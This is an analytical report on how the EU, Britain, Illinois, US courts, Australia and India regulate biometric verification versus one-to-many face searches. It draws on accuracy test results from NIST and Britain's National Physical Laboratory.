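| Camera at a stadium entrance screens for banned visitors | Everyone on the banned list | Yes, by stepping in front of it | No |
| Corridor recognises registered visitors as they walk through | Everyone registered | Yes, by registering | No |
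| Police search footage from cameras in stadium walls after an incident | A biometric database | No | Yes |
| Broadcaster searches its archive for public figures | A reference database | No | Yes |

In the roadside check, the simplest case, the officer's device compares the driver's live fingerprint only with the one stored on the card the driver carries, so the check involves one record. If the device sent the print to a police database instead, it would start a one-to-many search, though the driver would notice no difference. Even then, the driver would be present, and Recital 33 preserves the power of police to identify people during in-person identity checks without the authorisation that a live remote search requires.

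The Commission finds that the system at the stadium entrance isn't remote, even though it searches a list of banned people for each arrival, because visitors must actively step in front of it to get in. The finding doesn't depend on the number of records. This is a weak form of participation, since somebody who has paid for a ticket has little choice but to face the camera, and a banned visitor hasn't agreed to be on the list.

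The corridor is harder to defend. Cameras photograph people from several angles without stopping them, and the system compares them with a database of registered visitors. Security staff or automatic doors then remove anyone who isn't registered. The Commission reasons that people who registered are actively participating. But the system can only identify unregistered people by scanning them too and comparing them with the whole database. Perhaps walking into a clearly marked corridor also counts as participation, but that reason doesn't appear in the example.

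In another example, a residential building scans people at the entrance and checks them against the biometric data of residents who agreed to register. The Commission treats this as verification, although the Act defines verification as one-to-one. Australia's Identity Verification Services Act, by contrast, regulates one-to-one and one-to-many services separately.

There is a reasonable case for basing the legal test on whether people take part. The systems that worry lawmakers most can search for thousands of people without their knowledge, while a person at a gate knows that a check is happening and can object to the result. However, participation doesn't reduce the number of false matches. Suppose a stadium compares each of 40,000 visitors with a banned list of 2,000 people, using a system with a false match rate of one in a million. By the N × f rule, the system should produce about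 80 false matches at each event. The operator could reduce these with a stricter threshold, but the entrance has the same statistical problem as any other search and isn't subject to the duties that Annex III would impose.

The participation test can also be too broad. A broadcaster looking for politicians in its own archive is running a high-risk system, because the people in the footage don't take part in the identification. Police who group the faces in crime-scene footage fall outside the high-risk category as long as they use only material from the scene and don't match it against an outside database. The Commission reasons that they haven't yet established anyone's identity.

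The EU's distinction depends only partly on the form of the query, so software couldn't fully enforce it from the requests alone. Software can count how many records it compares, but it generally can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it took part willingly.

### Airports and the limits of consent

EU data protection law reaches a different result for systems much like the corridor. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) specially protects biometric data used to identify a person uniquely, in one-to-one checks as well as searches. In February 2024 the French regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, whether airports and airlines could use face recognition to move passengers through security, baggage drop-off, boarding and lounges. The request didn't cover border control or policing. The Board answered in May with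 *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024), which compares four ways to store the template, the numerical description of a passenger's face.

| Where the template is | Who can unlock it | Comparison | Typical storage period | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the passenger's phone | Passenger | 1:1 | Under the passenger's control | Acceptable in principle, with safeguards |
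| Airport database | Passenger, who holds the key | 1:1 | Up to a year after the last flight, or until the passport expires | Acceptable in principle, if the airport justifies the period |
| Airport database | Airport | 1:N, all enrolled passengers expected over several days | 48 hours | Incompatible |
| Airline's cloud database | Airline or its contractor | 1:N, potentially all the airline's customers | As long as the customer has an account | Incompatible |

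The second arrangement shows that using a central database doesn't by itself rule a system out. The airport stores an encrypted template for each passenger under an index number that reveals nothing about who they are. At a checkpoint, the passenger's phone supplies the key, the system uses the index number to fetch one template, and the checkpoint equipment decrypts it and makes the comparison. The Board's minimum safeguards also require that the key stay at the checkpoint, that the equipment keep no log of templates and that the central database have no internet connection. If the design works as intended, each request can unlock only one template, and the airport can't search them all because it doesn't hold the keys, which is a much stronger guarantee than a promise not to search.

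The other two databases fail for three main reasons. A single breach could expose many people, who can't change their faces the way they would change a password. Passengers also lose control over how the operator uses their data. Finally, the gain in speed and convenience is slight, and the operator could achieve much the same result by using a template on the passenger's phone or having staff check a boarding pass.

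Consent doesn't solve these problems, because processing must be necessary and proportionate even when passengers explicitly agree to it. The Board made this point without examining whether their consent would be valid. Its opinion is stricter about scanning people who haven't enrolled than the Commission's account of the corridor is. An operator relying on consent would need it from everyone whose face the cameras scan, so the Board suggests separate, clearly marked lanes for passengers who want to use the system.

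Some other ways of narrowing the query were also insufficient, such as having the central server send the checkpoint only a yes or no, or having the airport delete everything after 48 hours. The Board accepted that quick deletion reduces the risk from a breach, but it didn't treat the period as decisive because the operator could change it later. The airport's smaller gallery wasn't enough either, even though the Board noted that the airline's system could search on a much larger scale.

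It is difficult to say how much of this result comes from one-to-many matching itself, because the passenger holds the template or the key in every 1:1 arrangement and the company holds the key in every 1:N arrangement. A conventional search has to be able to read every template it compares, so the company needs the key. The Board rejected the central databases mostly on grounds of security, control and the availability of less intrusive alternatives. Its reasons did not include false matches, which increase with N.

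The Board considers even a one-to-one face check excessive where the law requires no identity check, because it would collect data that the airport doesn't need. Some European countries, for example, don't require airlines to check identity documents at every checkpoint, and Nordic citizens can travel between Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden without a passport.

Spain's data protection agency later fined Aena, the company that runs the country's main airports, €10,043,002 over its biometric boarding programme. According to Aena (2025), the penalty concerned a "formal obligation" to carry out a proper data protection impact assessment before the programme began. Aena had prepared assessments and disputes the agency's view that they were inadequate. It called the fine disproportionate and said it would challenge it in court. It also said that no data had leaked, that passengers had given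 informed consent, and that it hoped to restart the programme as soon as possible.

On that account, the infringement was a failure to assess the system properly, not the use of one-to-many matching as such. The form of the query can still matter in such a case, because a GDPR impact assessment must examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. After the Board's opinion, an airport that chooses a central search would have to explain why a one-to-one check with a passenger's phone isn't enough. Aena's point about consent doesn't explain this, and its point about leaks is only part of an explanation, since the duty to assess risks applies before anything goes wrong.

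### Britain's plan for three kinds of police search

British police use face recognition in three ways. Retrospective searches compare images from an investigation, such as doorbell footage, with photographs taken on arrest. Live systems compare passers-by with a watchlist. In what the police call operator-initiated searches, an officer photographs somebody with a phone app to find out who they are.

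No British statute deals specifically with face recognition, whether it is used to check an identity or to search for one. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court did not object to the software's ability to search.

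The government opened a consultation on 4 December 2025 (Home Office, 2025) and responded on 4 November 2026. It plans a law requiring police use of facial recognition to be "intelligence led and proportionate", according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Police could use the technology only when officers believe that wanted people could be present in an area. Software would have to pass independent tests for bias. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop forces that break the rules from using the technology. Police and private businesses would have separate legal codes of practice.

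The test about wanted people fits live cameras, but it is weak because wanted people could be present in almost any busy town centre. It is unclear how the test would apply to a retrospective search, where the police already have the image and want a name, or to an officer-initiated search, where the person is standing in front of the officer. The announcement doesn't set a separate test for each type of search or specify who would have to authorise any of them.

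In its full consultation response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises "specific powers and obligations for those authorised to use these technologies". This commitment concerns which bodies may search, not whether a judge or senior officer must approve a particular search. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the framework would be part of the Police Reform Bill and would cover police and other public bodies in England and Wales that use biometrics for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work. The consultation drew 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, which the Home Office didn't treat as representative of public opinion.

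Some of the limits ministers have in mind concern purpose. For example, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said she wouldn't expect the police to use live face recognition for an unpaid parking fine, as TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reported. A rule like that could work by keeping people with parking fines off watchlists, but the cameras would still scan the same number of passers-by.

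William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies. He welcomed the plan but found it short of detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and which safeguards will be in the statute and which only in the code. That choice matters because ministers can usually revise a code more easily than Parliament can amend an Act. Webster also expects face recognition to spread to body-worn cameras and drones. A body-worn camera that scanned continuously would combine a live search with an officer-initiated one, so a law written for today's three types of face recognition might soon need a fourth.

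Civil liberties groups want tighter conditions on searches. Liberty told the consultation that the framework should cover all three types and supports a model similar to the EU's. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, would ban police use that doesn't meet statutory criteria, including a purpose of preventing or detecting serious harm. It would also require reasonable suspicion tied to the circumstances of each deployment, and considers this especially important for officer-initiated searches and for the locations and watchlists of live ones. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) also calls for legislation on all three types, and extends the argument to systems that draw inferences about people.

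In November 2026, London's Metropolitan Police began a trial of officer-initiated searches with 100 officers. Big Brother Watch (2026) objects that people in Britain generally don't have to identify themselves to the police unless they have broken the law, and that the app lets an officer get around this by pointing a camera at them. The group also says that black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of such scans in South Wales but 7 percent of the population. This comparison doesn't separate officers' choices about whom to scan from differences in where they patrol.

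The app is also a useful test of the EU approach. It can identify a person who has withheld their identity, whereas the Commission's roadside fingerprint check confirms an identity the driver has offered. The two seem similar when an officer uses the app to scan one person at a time. If standing in front of the officer counts as active involvement, the EU definition of remote identification doesn't distinguish between them, but a test based on the number of records searched would.

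### Illinois and the moment of collection

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, the law behind the ACLU's case against Clearview, does not distinguish between checks and searches. Before a private company takes a fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It may not sell the data, and it must publish a schedule for destroying it. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation, or $5,000 if the company acted intentionally or recklessly.

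The same duties therefore apply to a company that checks one employee's fingerprint and to one that searches a million faces. The Six Flags amusement park chain took a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass, and in 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court allowed his mother to sue without showing any further harm.

For a time, damages could depend on the number of queries. White Castle, a restaurant chain, required employees to scan a fingerprint to see their pay stubs and use its computers. In 2023 the same court ruled that every scan without proper consent was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that its damages could exceed $17 billion for about 9,500 workers. The state legislature amended the law in 2024 so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation for damages. Counting each scan separately had created enormous liability for routine identity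 checks, which the EU regards as less dangerous than searches.

In Illinois, where a company stores biometric data can matter more than how it runs the comparison. In 2022 a state appeals court dismissed a claim against Apple over the fingerprint and face recognition features on its phones, because the data stayed on users' devices and Apple neither possessed nor collected it. The European Data Protection Board gave similar weight to keeping a biometric template under the passenger's control.

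Under a rule on collection, unlike a rule on queries, regulators don't have to monitor what a company does with its database each day, because without consent it shouldn't have built the database at all. But if the written notice is broad enough, consent may cover both a harmless check and a much wider search. The Illinois law also exempts state and local government, so it doesn't directly limit searches by the police.

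### Warrants that search for whoever was nearby

A similar problem has arisen in American search law over location records. Police use an ordinary warrant to request a named suspect's data, but they use a geofence warrant to ask a company which phones were at a given place and time. They used a geofence warrant after an armed robber took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019.

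The warrant to Google worked in three stages. Google first searched its location records for phones within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour and returned 19 accounts without names. It then gave the police two hours of movements for nine of those accounts, and finally the identities of three account holders. One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

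The courts disagreed about how to view such a request. A federal trial judge found the warrant invalid in 2022 because the police lacked grounds to suspect everyone inside the circle, but she admitted the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit appeals court held in 2024 that obtaining two hours of data that Chatrie had voluntarily shared with Google wasn't a search under the Constitution. The full court upheld the outcome in 2025 without agreeing on a reason. In *United States v. Smith*, the Fifth Circuit ruled in 2024 that geofence warrants are general warrants, which the Fourth Amendment forbids, because Google had to look through 592 million accounts to answer one.

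The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to decide in *Chatrie v. United States* whether carrying out the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. A central difficulty is whether to measure the size of the query by the results police received or by the records Google's computers examined. The police saw unnamed data on 19 people and learned three names, but the computers searched the records of hundreds of millions of people, almost all of whom had never been near the credit union. A face search raises the same question, since the software compares the image with every record in the gallery but shows the officer only a few.

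In December 2023, while the case was still in the appeals courts, Google announced that it would move users' location history from its servers to their phones. The change leaves Google without a central database to search in response to a geofence warrant, so the question matters less for its own records.

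## National identity services that allow checks and restrict searches

Australia kept passport and visa photographs in government databases but restricted how officials may search them. The Identity Verification Services Act 2023 lets agencies and companies check a face against one record but allows one-to-many searches for only one purpose. The Act is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of regulating queries, because police already had access to a national search service when Parliament passed it in December 2023.

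### What the earlier bill would have allowed

In October 2017 Australia's federal, state and territory leaders agreed to share identity records through a central hub. The hub passes an agency's request to the body that holds the records, such as the passport office, whose software makes the comparison and returns an answer. The Face Verification Service handles one-to-one checks, and the Face Identification Service handles one-to-many searches.

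Before the Act, the Department of Home Affairs' *Face Identification Service (FIS) Access Policy* (2018) limited both the form and the purpose of searches. An officer submitted a photograph with details such as age range and gender, and normally received at most the 20 closest matches. Names and birth dates appeared only after the officer shortlisted an image. Police could search when investigating an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. With extra approval, they could also search for witnesses to such an offence.

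In 2018 the government introduced a bill to give the services a legal basis, and it reintroduced the bill in July 2019 after the first one lapsed. Petrie (2019), in *Identity-matching Services Bill 2019 and Australian Passports Amendment (Identity-matching Services) Bill 2019*, a briefing for members of parliament, explains that the bill was wider than the policy. The bill covered the investigation of any offence, along with national security, community safety and road safety. A Senate committee warned that agencies could match the faces of people suspected of jaywalking. The bill also left out the agreed limits on how much information a search could return, so officials could have relaxed them without asking Parliament.

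The Human Rights Law Centre argued that the Australian bill was harsher than British police practice. British forces compared faces with a watchlist of suspects and missing people, while the bill would in effect have put everyone with government identification on such a list.

In October 2019 Parliament's intelligence and security committee called for the bill to be redrafted with stronger privacy safeguards. Members of both main parties supported this, according to the Law Council of Australia's *Report on identity-matching strikes the right balance*. The bill lapsed in April 2022. Its replacement dropped three of the planned services, including one for finding people who held several driver licences, according to *Identity Verification Services Bill 2023* (Hamilton, Nielfi and colleagues, 2023). *Gov to scale back one-to-many face matching by law enforcement* (iTnews, 2023) described the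 new limits on police searches as a likely "substantial walk-back".

### What sections 15 to 20 allow

Section 15 covers the Document Verification Service, which compares details such as a name and licence number with the issuing agency's record. It doesn't use faces. The reply is limited to a match or no match, and may include reasons for a mismatch.

Sections 19 and 20 cover one-to-one face checks. Any government agency or private body can request one if it has signed a participation agreement, a contract with the department that runs the hub. The person being checked must expressly consent, except in some cases that involve protected identities. Private bodies learn only whether the face matched, which reveals less than a similarity score would.

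Government agencies can receive more, including the photograph on file, although only staff trained in comparing faces may handle it. The Act doesn't appear to require the agency to send a photograph, because a name or date of birth also counts as face-matching information, so a one-to-one request can retrieve a named person's picture. The distinction between checks and searches doesn't prevent this, and the protection comes instead from consent and limits on the purpose of a request.

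Sections 16 to 18 allow one kind of one-to-many search, under these conditions:

- The requester must be an approved officer of a law enforcement, intelligence or witness protection body, with training in comparing faces.
- The request must contain a single facial image and specify which kinds of identity document to search.
- A more senior officer must endorse the request, but may do so after it has gone to the hub.
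- The search must serve to protect somebody with a legally assumed identity or in witness protection, or one of their associates.

The Parliament of Australia's *Identity Verification Services Bill 2023 Explanatory Memorandum* (2023) gives the example of a police officer about to infiltrate a criminal organisation. A search with the officer's photograph could find a driver licence in the officer's real name, or one left over from an earlier operation. The agency could then arrange to keep that document out of the checking services, in case a criminal tried to use them to expose the officer.

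The limit on purpose restricts these searches far more than the rules about form do. Software can't enforce that limit, so enforcement depends on the endorsing officer, who works for the same agency as the requester. The EU, by contrast, requires a court or independent authority to approve live police searches. Hamilton and colleagues also note that the bill didn't define an "associate". Unlike the 2018 policy, the Act doesn't cap the number of candidates a search may return.

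The Act does not directly ban other searches. It authorises the department to run the services for listed purposes. According to the memorandum, any other one-to-many matching through them is unauthorised "and will therefore be prohibited". This reasoning applies only to searches through the national services.

Each participation agreement must provide for annual audits and allow the department to suspend or terminate a user's access for breaking the rules. Users may not build profiles of the people they check, or use a match as the only evidence of a person's identity in court proceedings against them. The Attorney-General's Department's *Terms of Reference* for a review of the Act describe suspension or termination as the current penalty for breaking an agreement. However, section 10A also treats many breaches as interference with privacy under Australia's main privacy law, which has its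 own penalties.

The Act doesn't limit how many one-to-one checks a user may make, though an agreement could. For now, the face service's low traffic offers some protection against someone trying to identify a stranger by checking his face against every passport, because auditors should notice so many checks. About half of Australia's 27 million people have a passport, so the attempt would take more than five times as many checks as the service handled in 2024–25. Auditors might miss it if face checks became as common as document checks, which exceeded 133 million that year.

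### Checks and searches before and after

The one-to-many rules took effect on 14 June 2024, 17 days before the end of the Australian financial year. Almost all of 2023–24 was therefore before the change, and 2024–25 is the first full year after it. The figures come from the Attorney-General's Department's *Identity Verification Services Act 2023 Annual Report 2023–24* and its *Annual Report 2024–25*.

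| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one face checks | 1,943,804 | 2,492,804 |
| Agencies making face checks | 6 | 1 |
| One-to-many face searches | 74 | 0 |
| Document checks | 121,537,990 | 133,140,077 |
| Users suspended | 1 | 0 |
| Data breaches | 0 | 0 |

According to the department, agencies made all 74 searches before the Act commenced, under the agreements then in force. Searches stopped while checks rose by 28 percent, as expected from a law that separates the two. The checking service could at least operate without a general search service.

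There are two reasons not to credit the Act with much more than that. First, the rise in checks looks like a recovery, since the explanatory memorandum puts the 2022–23 figure at about 2.6 million, slightly more than in 2024–25. Second, searches were already rare before the law changed. Agencies made about one search for every 26,000 checks, even though policy allowed searches for a long list of crimes.

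The small gallery may explain part of the fall from 74 to zero. In 2023, according to Hamilton and colleagues, the search service could check citizenship and visa records but not yet the states' driver licence photographs, which would cover about 80 percent of Australians. A detective looking for an unknown suspect born in Australia had little reason to use it. The fall therefore doesn't show how well the ban would hold if the gallery were more useful to police.

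The annual count of zero also covers searches that the Act allows. Either no agency needed to protect an undercover officer this way during the year, or agencies used another method, or none had completed the steps needed to use the service. The annual figures don't distinguish between these explanations, so it is unclear how many searches the ban prevented.

The one-to-one figures also reflect use by only a few agencies. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, must assess the services every year. Its *IVS Assessment Report Summary* (2024) identifies the Australian Taxation Office as the only regular user of face checks. The tax office compares people's faces with their passport photographs when they set up a government login. The foreign affairs department also made 68 test requests. This differs from the department's count of six agencies.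 The department may have counted every agency that used the service during the year, while the OAIC described the position on 30 June. However, the OAIC's table for the whole year also lists only the tax office and the foreign affairs department.

Private companies still couldn't use the face service in June 2026, although some were building connections to it, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *IVS Newsletter* (2026). So the rule that companies receive only a match or no match has never been tested on face checks. More than 2,000 companies have used the document service, which has a similar rule, but its records contain no faces.

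### How closely anyone checked

The OAIC's first assessment found that the department was mostly managing face checks properly, with two medium privacy risks. Some compliance documents were out of date, and the agreement with the tax office did not clearly state two terms that the Act requires. One was a duty to destroy face images when they were no longer needed, and the other allowed the agency that supplied the records to limit their use. The department agreed to fix both problems.

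The second assessment, the OAIC's *Identity Verification Services assessment of the Document Verification Service Hub*, delivered in November 2025, covered document checks and identified four medium risks. One concerned the department's own auditing. An internal audit had recommended that the department explain the annual audit requirement more clearly to users and carry out a formal risk assessment, and the OAIC thought the department should already have done both. The assessment examined the department's conduct, not that of the companies and agencies making the requests.

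The absence of suspensions in 2024–25 is therefore weak evidence that users followed the rules. The department began collecting compliance statements under the new agreements only in October 2025. By June 2026 it had received more than 900, while over 2,300 organisations were using the document service. Users audit themselves before completing the statements, though the department also commissions some independent audits.

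In June 2026 the department promised its 2025–26 report would be available soon. The Act gives it until the end of December to deliver the report to the minister. A statutory review led by Ken Saurajen has begun and should finish by 14 June 2027. It will consider whether to add civil penalties for breaking participation agreements, and whether the Act's purposes still meet public expectations.

South Australia and Victoria have joined Western Australia in signing agreements for a national database of driver licence photographs, which the department will store centrally as face templates. The photographs are for one-to-one checks, which people without a passport currently can't use. But the same database would make one-to-many searches much more useful, and a future parliament could permit them without collecting any more photographs. By then, the pressure to relax the ban is likely to be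 greater than it was in 2024–25.

### Searches outside the national hub

The annual reports count only requests made through the national services, so the official figure remains zero even if state police search their own photographs or an officer uses a commercial website.

Such alternatives existed well before the Act. Petrie describes a Northern Territory police system with about 100,000 images, which identified around 300 people from photographs and security footage in an early 2015 trial. The 2018 policy on national searches stated that its limits on offences didn't stop agencies in the same state from sharing identity information with each other.

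Queensland police used face recognition for security at the 2018 Commonwealth Games. They had expected a database of 46 million images but had about 8 million, partly because the federal and state laws weren't ready in time. According to press reports cited by Petrie, the system couldn't identify any of 16 high-priority targets, and halfway through the Games police extended its use from security to "basic policing".

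The Australian Federal Police also tried a commercial service, Clearview AI. Officers in its child exploitation centre uploaded photographs during a free trial in 2019 and 2020, and in December 2021 the privacy commissioner found that the force had broken privacy law by doing so. The national search service was available for serious crimes at the time, so the officers weren't responding to a ban. Clearview's scraped database gave them a different set of images to search.

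All these cases predate the Act, so they can't show that it led police to move their searches elsewhere. To find out whether it did, an evaluator would need the number of searches each police force ran, in its own and commercial systems, before and after June 2024. The Act doesn't require this count, and it is unknown whether Australians now face fewer searches overall. The Act's record supports only the conclusion that a government can run a national checking service and leave its search function unused.

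### Aadhaar's limited replies and the search at enrolment

India's Aadhaar system makes similar distinctions on a much larger scale. The Unique Identification Authority of India has issued about 1.4 billion 12-digit numbers, each linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Banks, welfare offices and phone companies send the authority a person's number with a fingerprint, face image or other proof, and the authority compares that proof with the record under that number. It counted about 27 billion authentications in 2024–25, including those that used a code sent by text message.

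Under section 8 of India's Aadhaar Act 2016, the authority may answer a request to verify someone's identity with a yes or no, or share identity information other than "core" biometrics (fingerprints and iris scans). The basic service gives a yes or no, while a fuller service, which companies use to register customers, can return a name, address, date of birth and photograph. As in Australia, some one-to-one requests therefore disclose much more than whether two samples match.

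The law also limits police access. Section 29 forbids the authority to share core biometrics for any reason. A High Court judge can order the authority to disclose other identity information after hearing from it and the person concerned, and a senior official can direct disclosure for national security. Photographs aren't core biometrics, so police could obtain a photograph by court order and run it through their own face recognition system.

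In 2014, before the Act existed, India's Supreme Court barred the authority from giving people's biometrics to other agencies without their written consent, after a court in Goa had ordered the authority to help investigators with a rape case. In 2022 the authority opposed a request from Delhi police to match a robbery suspect's photograph and fingerprints. It argued that authentication works only one-to-one and requires the person's Aadhaar number.

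India's national identity system uses one-to-one checks for authentication, but enrolment requires a one-to-many search. To ensure that nobody gets two identity numbers, the authority compares each new applicant's biometrics with those of everyone already enrolled. The law can restrict who uses this search and why, but without it India couldn't ensure that each number belongs to a different person.

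A false match in this search can delay or block an applicant's enrolment, and many people need the number to receive welfare. In 2012 the authority reported tests against a gallery of 84 million people. The system wrongly flagged 0.057 percent of new applicants as duplicates and missed 0.035 percent of real duplicates. By the N × f rule, the same software and threshold would wrongly flag about 1 percent of applicants in a gallery of 1.4 billion. The authority has had years to improve its software, and staff review suspected duplicates, so the actual rate may be much lower.

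Indian police have other galleries. The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022 lets them take fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of people they arrest, and a national crime records office can keep the data for 75 years. As in Australia, the limits on the national identity service don't apply to databases that police build for themselves.

Australia's abandoned bill included a search much like India's. Its One Person One Licence service would have compared a driver's face with the national licence database to find people with more than one licence. The 2023 Act omits this service, so drivers avoid a routine one-to-many search, but authorities have one fewer way to detect a person who holds licences under two names.

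## Accuracy tests and field records of face searches

Laws that restrict one-to-many searches more tightly than one-to-one checks are based on the assumption that searches do more harm. Laboratory tests measure how often software gives a wrong answer to each kind of query, while police and court records show some of what officers do with the answer.

### How NIST tests checks and searches

The US standards agency, NIST, tests one-to-one checks and one-to-many searches separately. For one-to-one checks, it sets each algorithm's threshold to produce a chosen false match rate, then reports the miss rate, the share of genuine pairs that the algorithm rejects. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) gives the results as of 19 October 2026. Neurotechnology competes in the test but reports NIST's figures for its rivals as well as its own. NIST's table lists one algorithm from each of 451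 developers.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Lowest miss rate | Median miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots with each other | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photographs with border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Border photographs with each other | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photographs with kiosk photographs | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

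The kiosks photograph travellers without an operator, and many of the pictures show a face tilted down or partly out of the frame. Even the best algorithm rejects about one in 30 genuine travellers on these images. A one-to-one check can therefore fail quite often, but the rejected traveller is present and can usually show a document to a member of staff.

NIST tests one-to-many searches in identification mode, which applies a threshold, and investigation mode, which doesn't, as Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* explains. Scores in investigation mode cover only searches for people who are in the gallery, so even an almost perfect score doesn't account for the wrong candidates a search returns when the person isn't there.

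IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one against a gallery of 12 million people. It also reported that the algorithm made over 40 percent fewer errors in border searches than its 2025 entry. The announcement does not include error rates. For comparison, the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.07 percent with a 12-million-person gallery in NIST's March 2025 results.

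NIST usually compares algorithms in identification mode at a false positive identification rate of 0.003, or three false positives per 1,000 searches, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*. Under the N × f rule, an algorithm that compares a photograph separately with each of 12 million enrolled people would need a false match rate of about one in 4 billion to meet that limit. The strictest rate in the one-to-one tests is one in a million. The best developers have therefore largely overcome the loss of accuracy that comes with larger galleries, at least on good photographs.

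NIST now requires new entrants to its one-to-many evaluation to reach a minimum standard in one-to-one checks first (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). One-to-one checks also show bias, with persistent differences between demographic groups in the September 2026 results (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

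These figures are less informative about pictures from street cameras. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports an error rate of around one in 1,000 in cooperative settings, depending on conditions. It finds that accuracy is much lower, and harder to measure, when police try to identify people from surveillance images.

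### Two algorithms for British police searches

On 4 December 2025 the Home Office published tests that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, ran on two search algorithms. One was Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, which police used to search the photographs of arrested people in the Police National Database. The other was an Idemia algorithm that the Home Office had chosen for a new national service.

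The laboratory used the same photographs for both. It recruited 401 people through acting agencies and the police cadets, and photographed them in custody style, with a phone and with ordinary cameras. The volunteers also took selfies. The gallery held about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between women and men and between Asian, Black and white people, plus one photograph of each volunteer. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

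The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows that Cognitec's software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches without a threshold. The differences between groups appeared when the laboratory applied thresholds.

| Ethnic group | False positive rate at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.9 | Enrolled people found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0% | 91% |
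| Asian | 4.0% | 0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0% | 87% |

At 0.8, the rate was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men. It was also higher for people under 42 than for older people.

The false positive rate for Black volunteers was more than 100 times the rate for white volunteers. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratio is imprecise. White volunteers supplied roughly 1,600 of the searches for people outside the gallery, so their rate of 0.04 percent represents about one false positive. Each volunteer also appears in about ten photographs, so one person who resembles someone in the gallery may cause several errors.

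Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false positive in the test, but the software then found only 91.9 percent of enrolled people. The misses still differed by ethnicity, as the software failed to find 13 percent of enrolled Black people and 2 percent of enrolled Asian people. Depending on the search, a miss may help a Black suspect avoid detection or leave a missing Black person unidentified.

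The Idemia algorithm did better, making no errors of either kind in any group at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981 on its own scale, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At 2,010, the overall false positive rate was 5 percent, and the significant differences were between age groups. At 7,727, the algorithm found 97.4 percent of enrolled Asian people, 95.2 percent of white people and 92.5 percent of Black people.

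Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec had released the older software in 2020 and updated it several times since. Much of the bias in the national system may therefore have come from the government's failure to replace an old product, rather than from an unavoidable problem with one-to-many searches.

### From the test gallery to the national database

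The Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, over 100 times as many as the test gallery's 180,000. The test recorded no false positives in 3,914 searches, but the true error rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.08 percent, about one test of this size in 20 would record none. By the N × f rule, that rate could grow to about 8 percent with 19 million photographs. This is an upper limit rather than a forecast, but the test can't rule it out, and the uncertainty is greater still because there were only 401 volunteers.

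The photographs were also much better than most crime-scene images. The volunteers' eyes were about 200 pixels apart in the test images, compared with an average of 38 pixels in NIST's border photographs, which an operator takes of a cooperating traveller. The laboratory warns that police may need to adjust the threshold when image quality changes, so the error-free range for Idemia's algorithm may not hold for doorbell footage.

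By contrast, the false positive rate for Black women may be lower in real searches than in the test because of the watchlist imbalance effect. Black women made up a sixth of the test gallery, which is probably far more than their share of people arrested in Britain.

A false match in a retrospective search mostly affects somebody in the database, who doesn't know that the search has taken place, whereas a false match in a street search affects the person the officer has photographed. The laboratory assumed that a retrospective search would return up to 200 candidates and a street search up to six, but it didn't test how well officers choose among them. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes two human checks on retrospective searches, first by a trained operator and then by an investigating officer, and says that the algorithm makes no decisions.

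Police forces have reasons to prefer a low threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 to reduce the bias, then reversed the change the next month after forces complained of getting fewer leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56 percent to 14 percent.

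It is hard to know how many useful leads the forces lost. On the laboratory's clear photographs, a threshold of 0.9 removed about 8 percent of correct matches, whereas the forces lost three-quarters of their potential matches. Many of the lost leads may have been wrong. Or poor images may have given correct matches low scores, in which case the higher threshold would have hidden many real suspects. To tell these explanations apart, the police would need to record which candidates turned out to be the right person.

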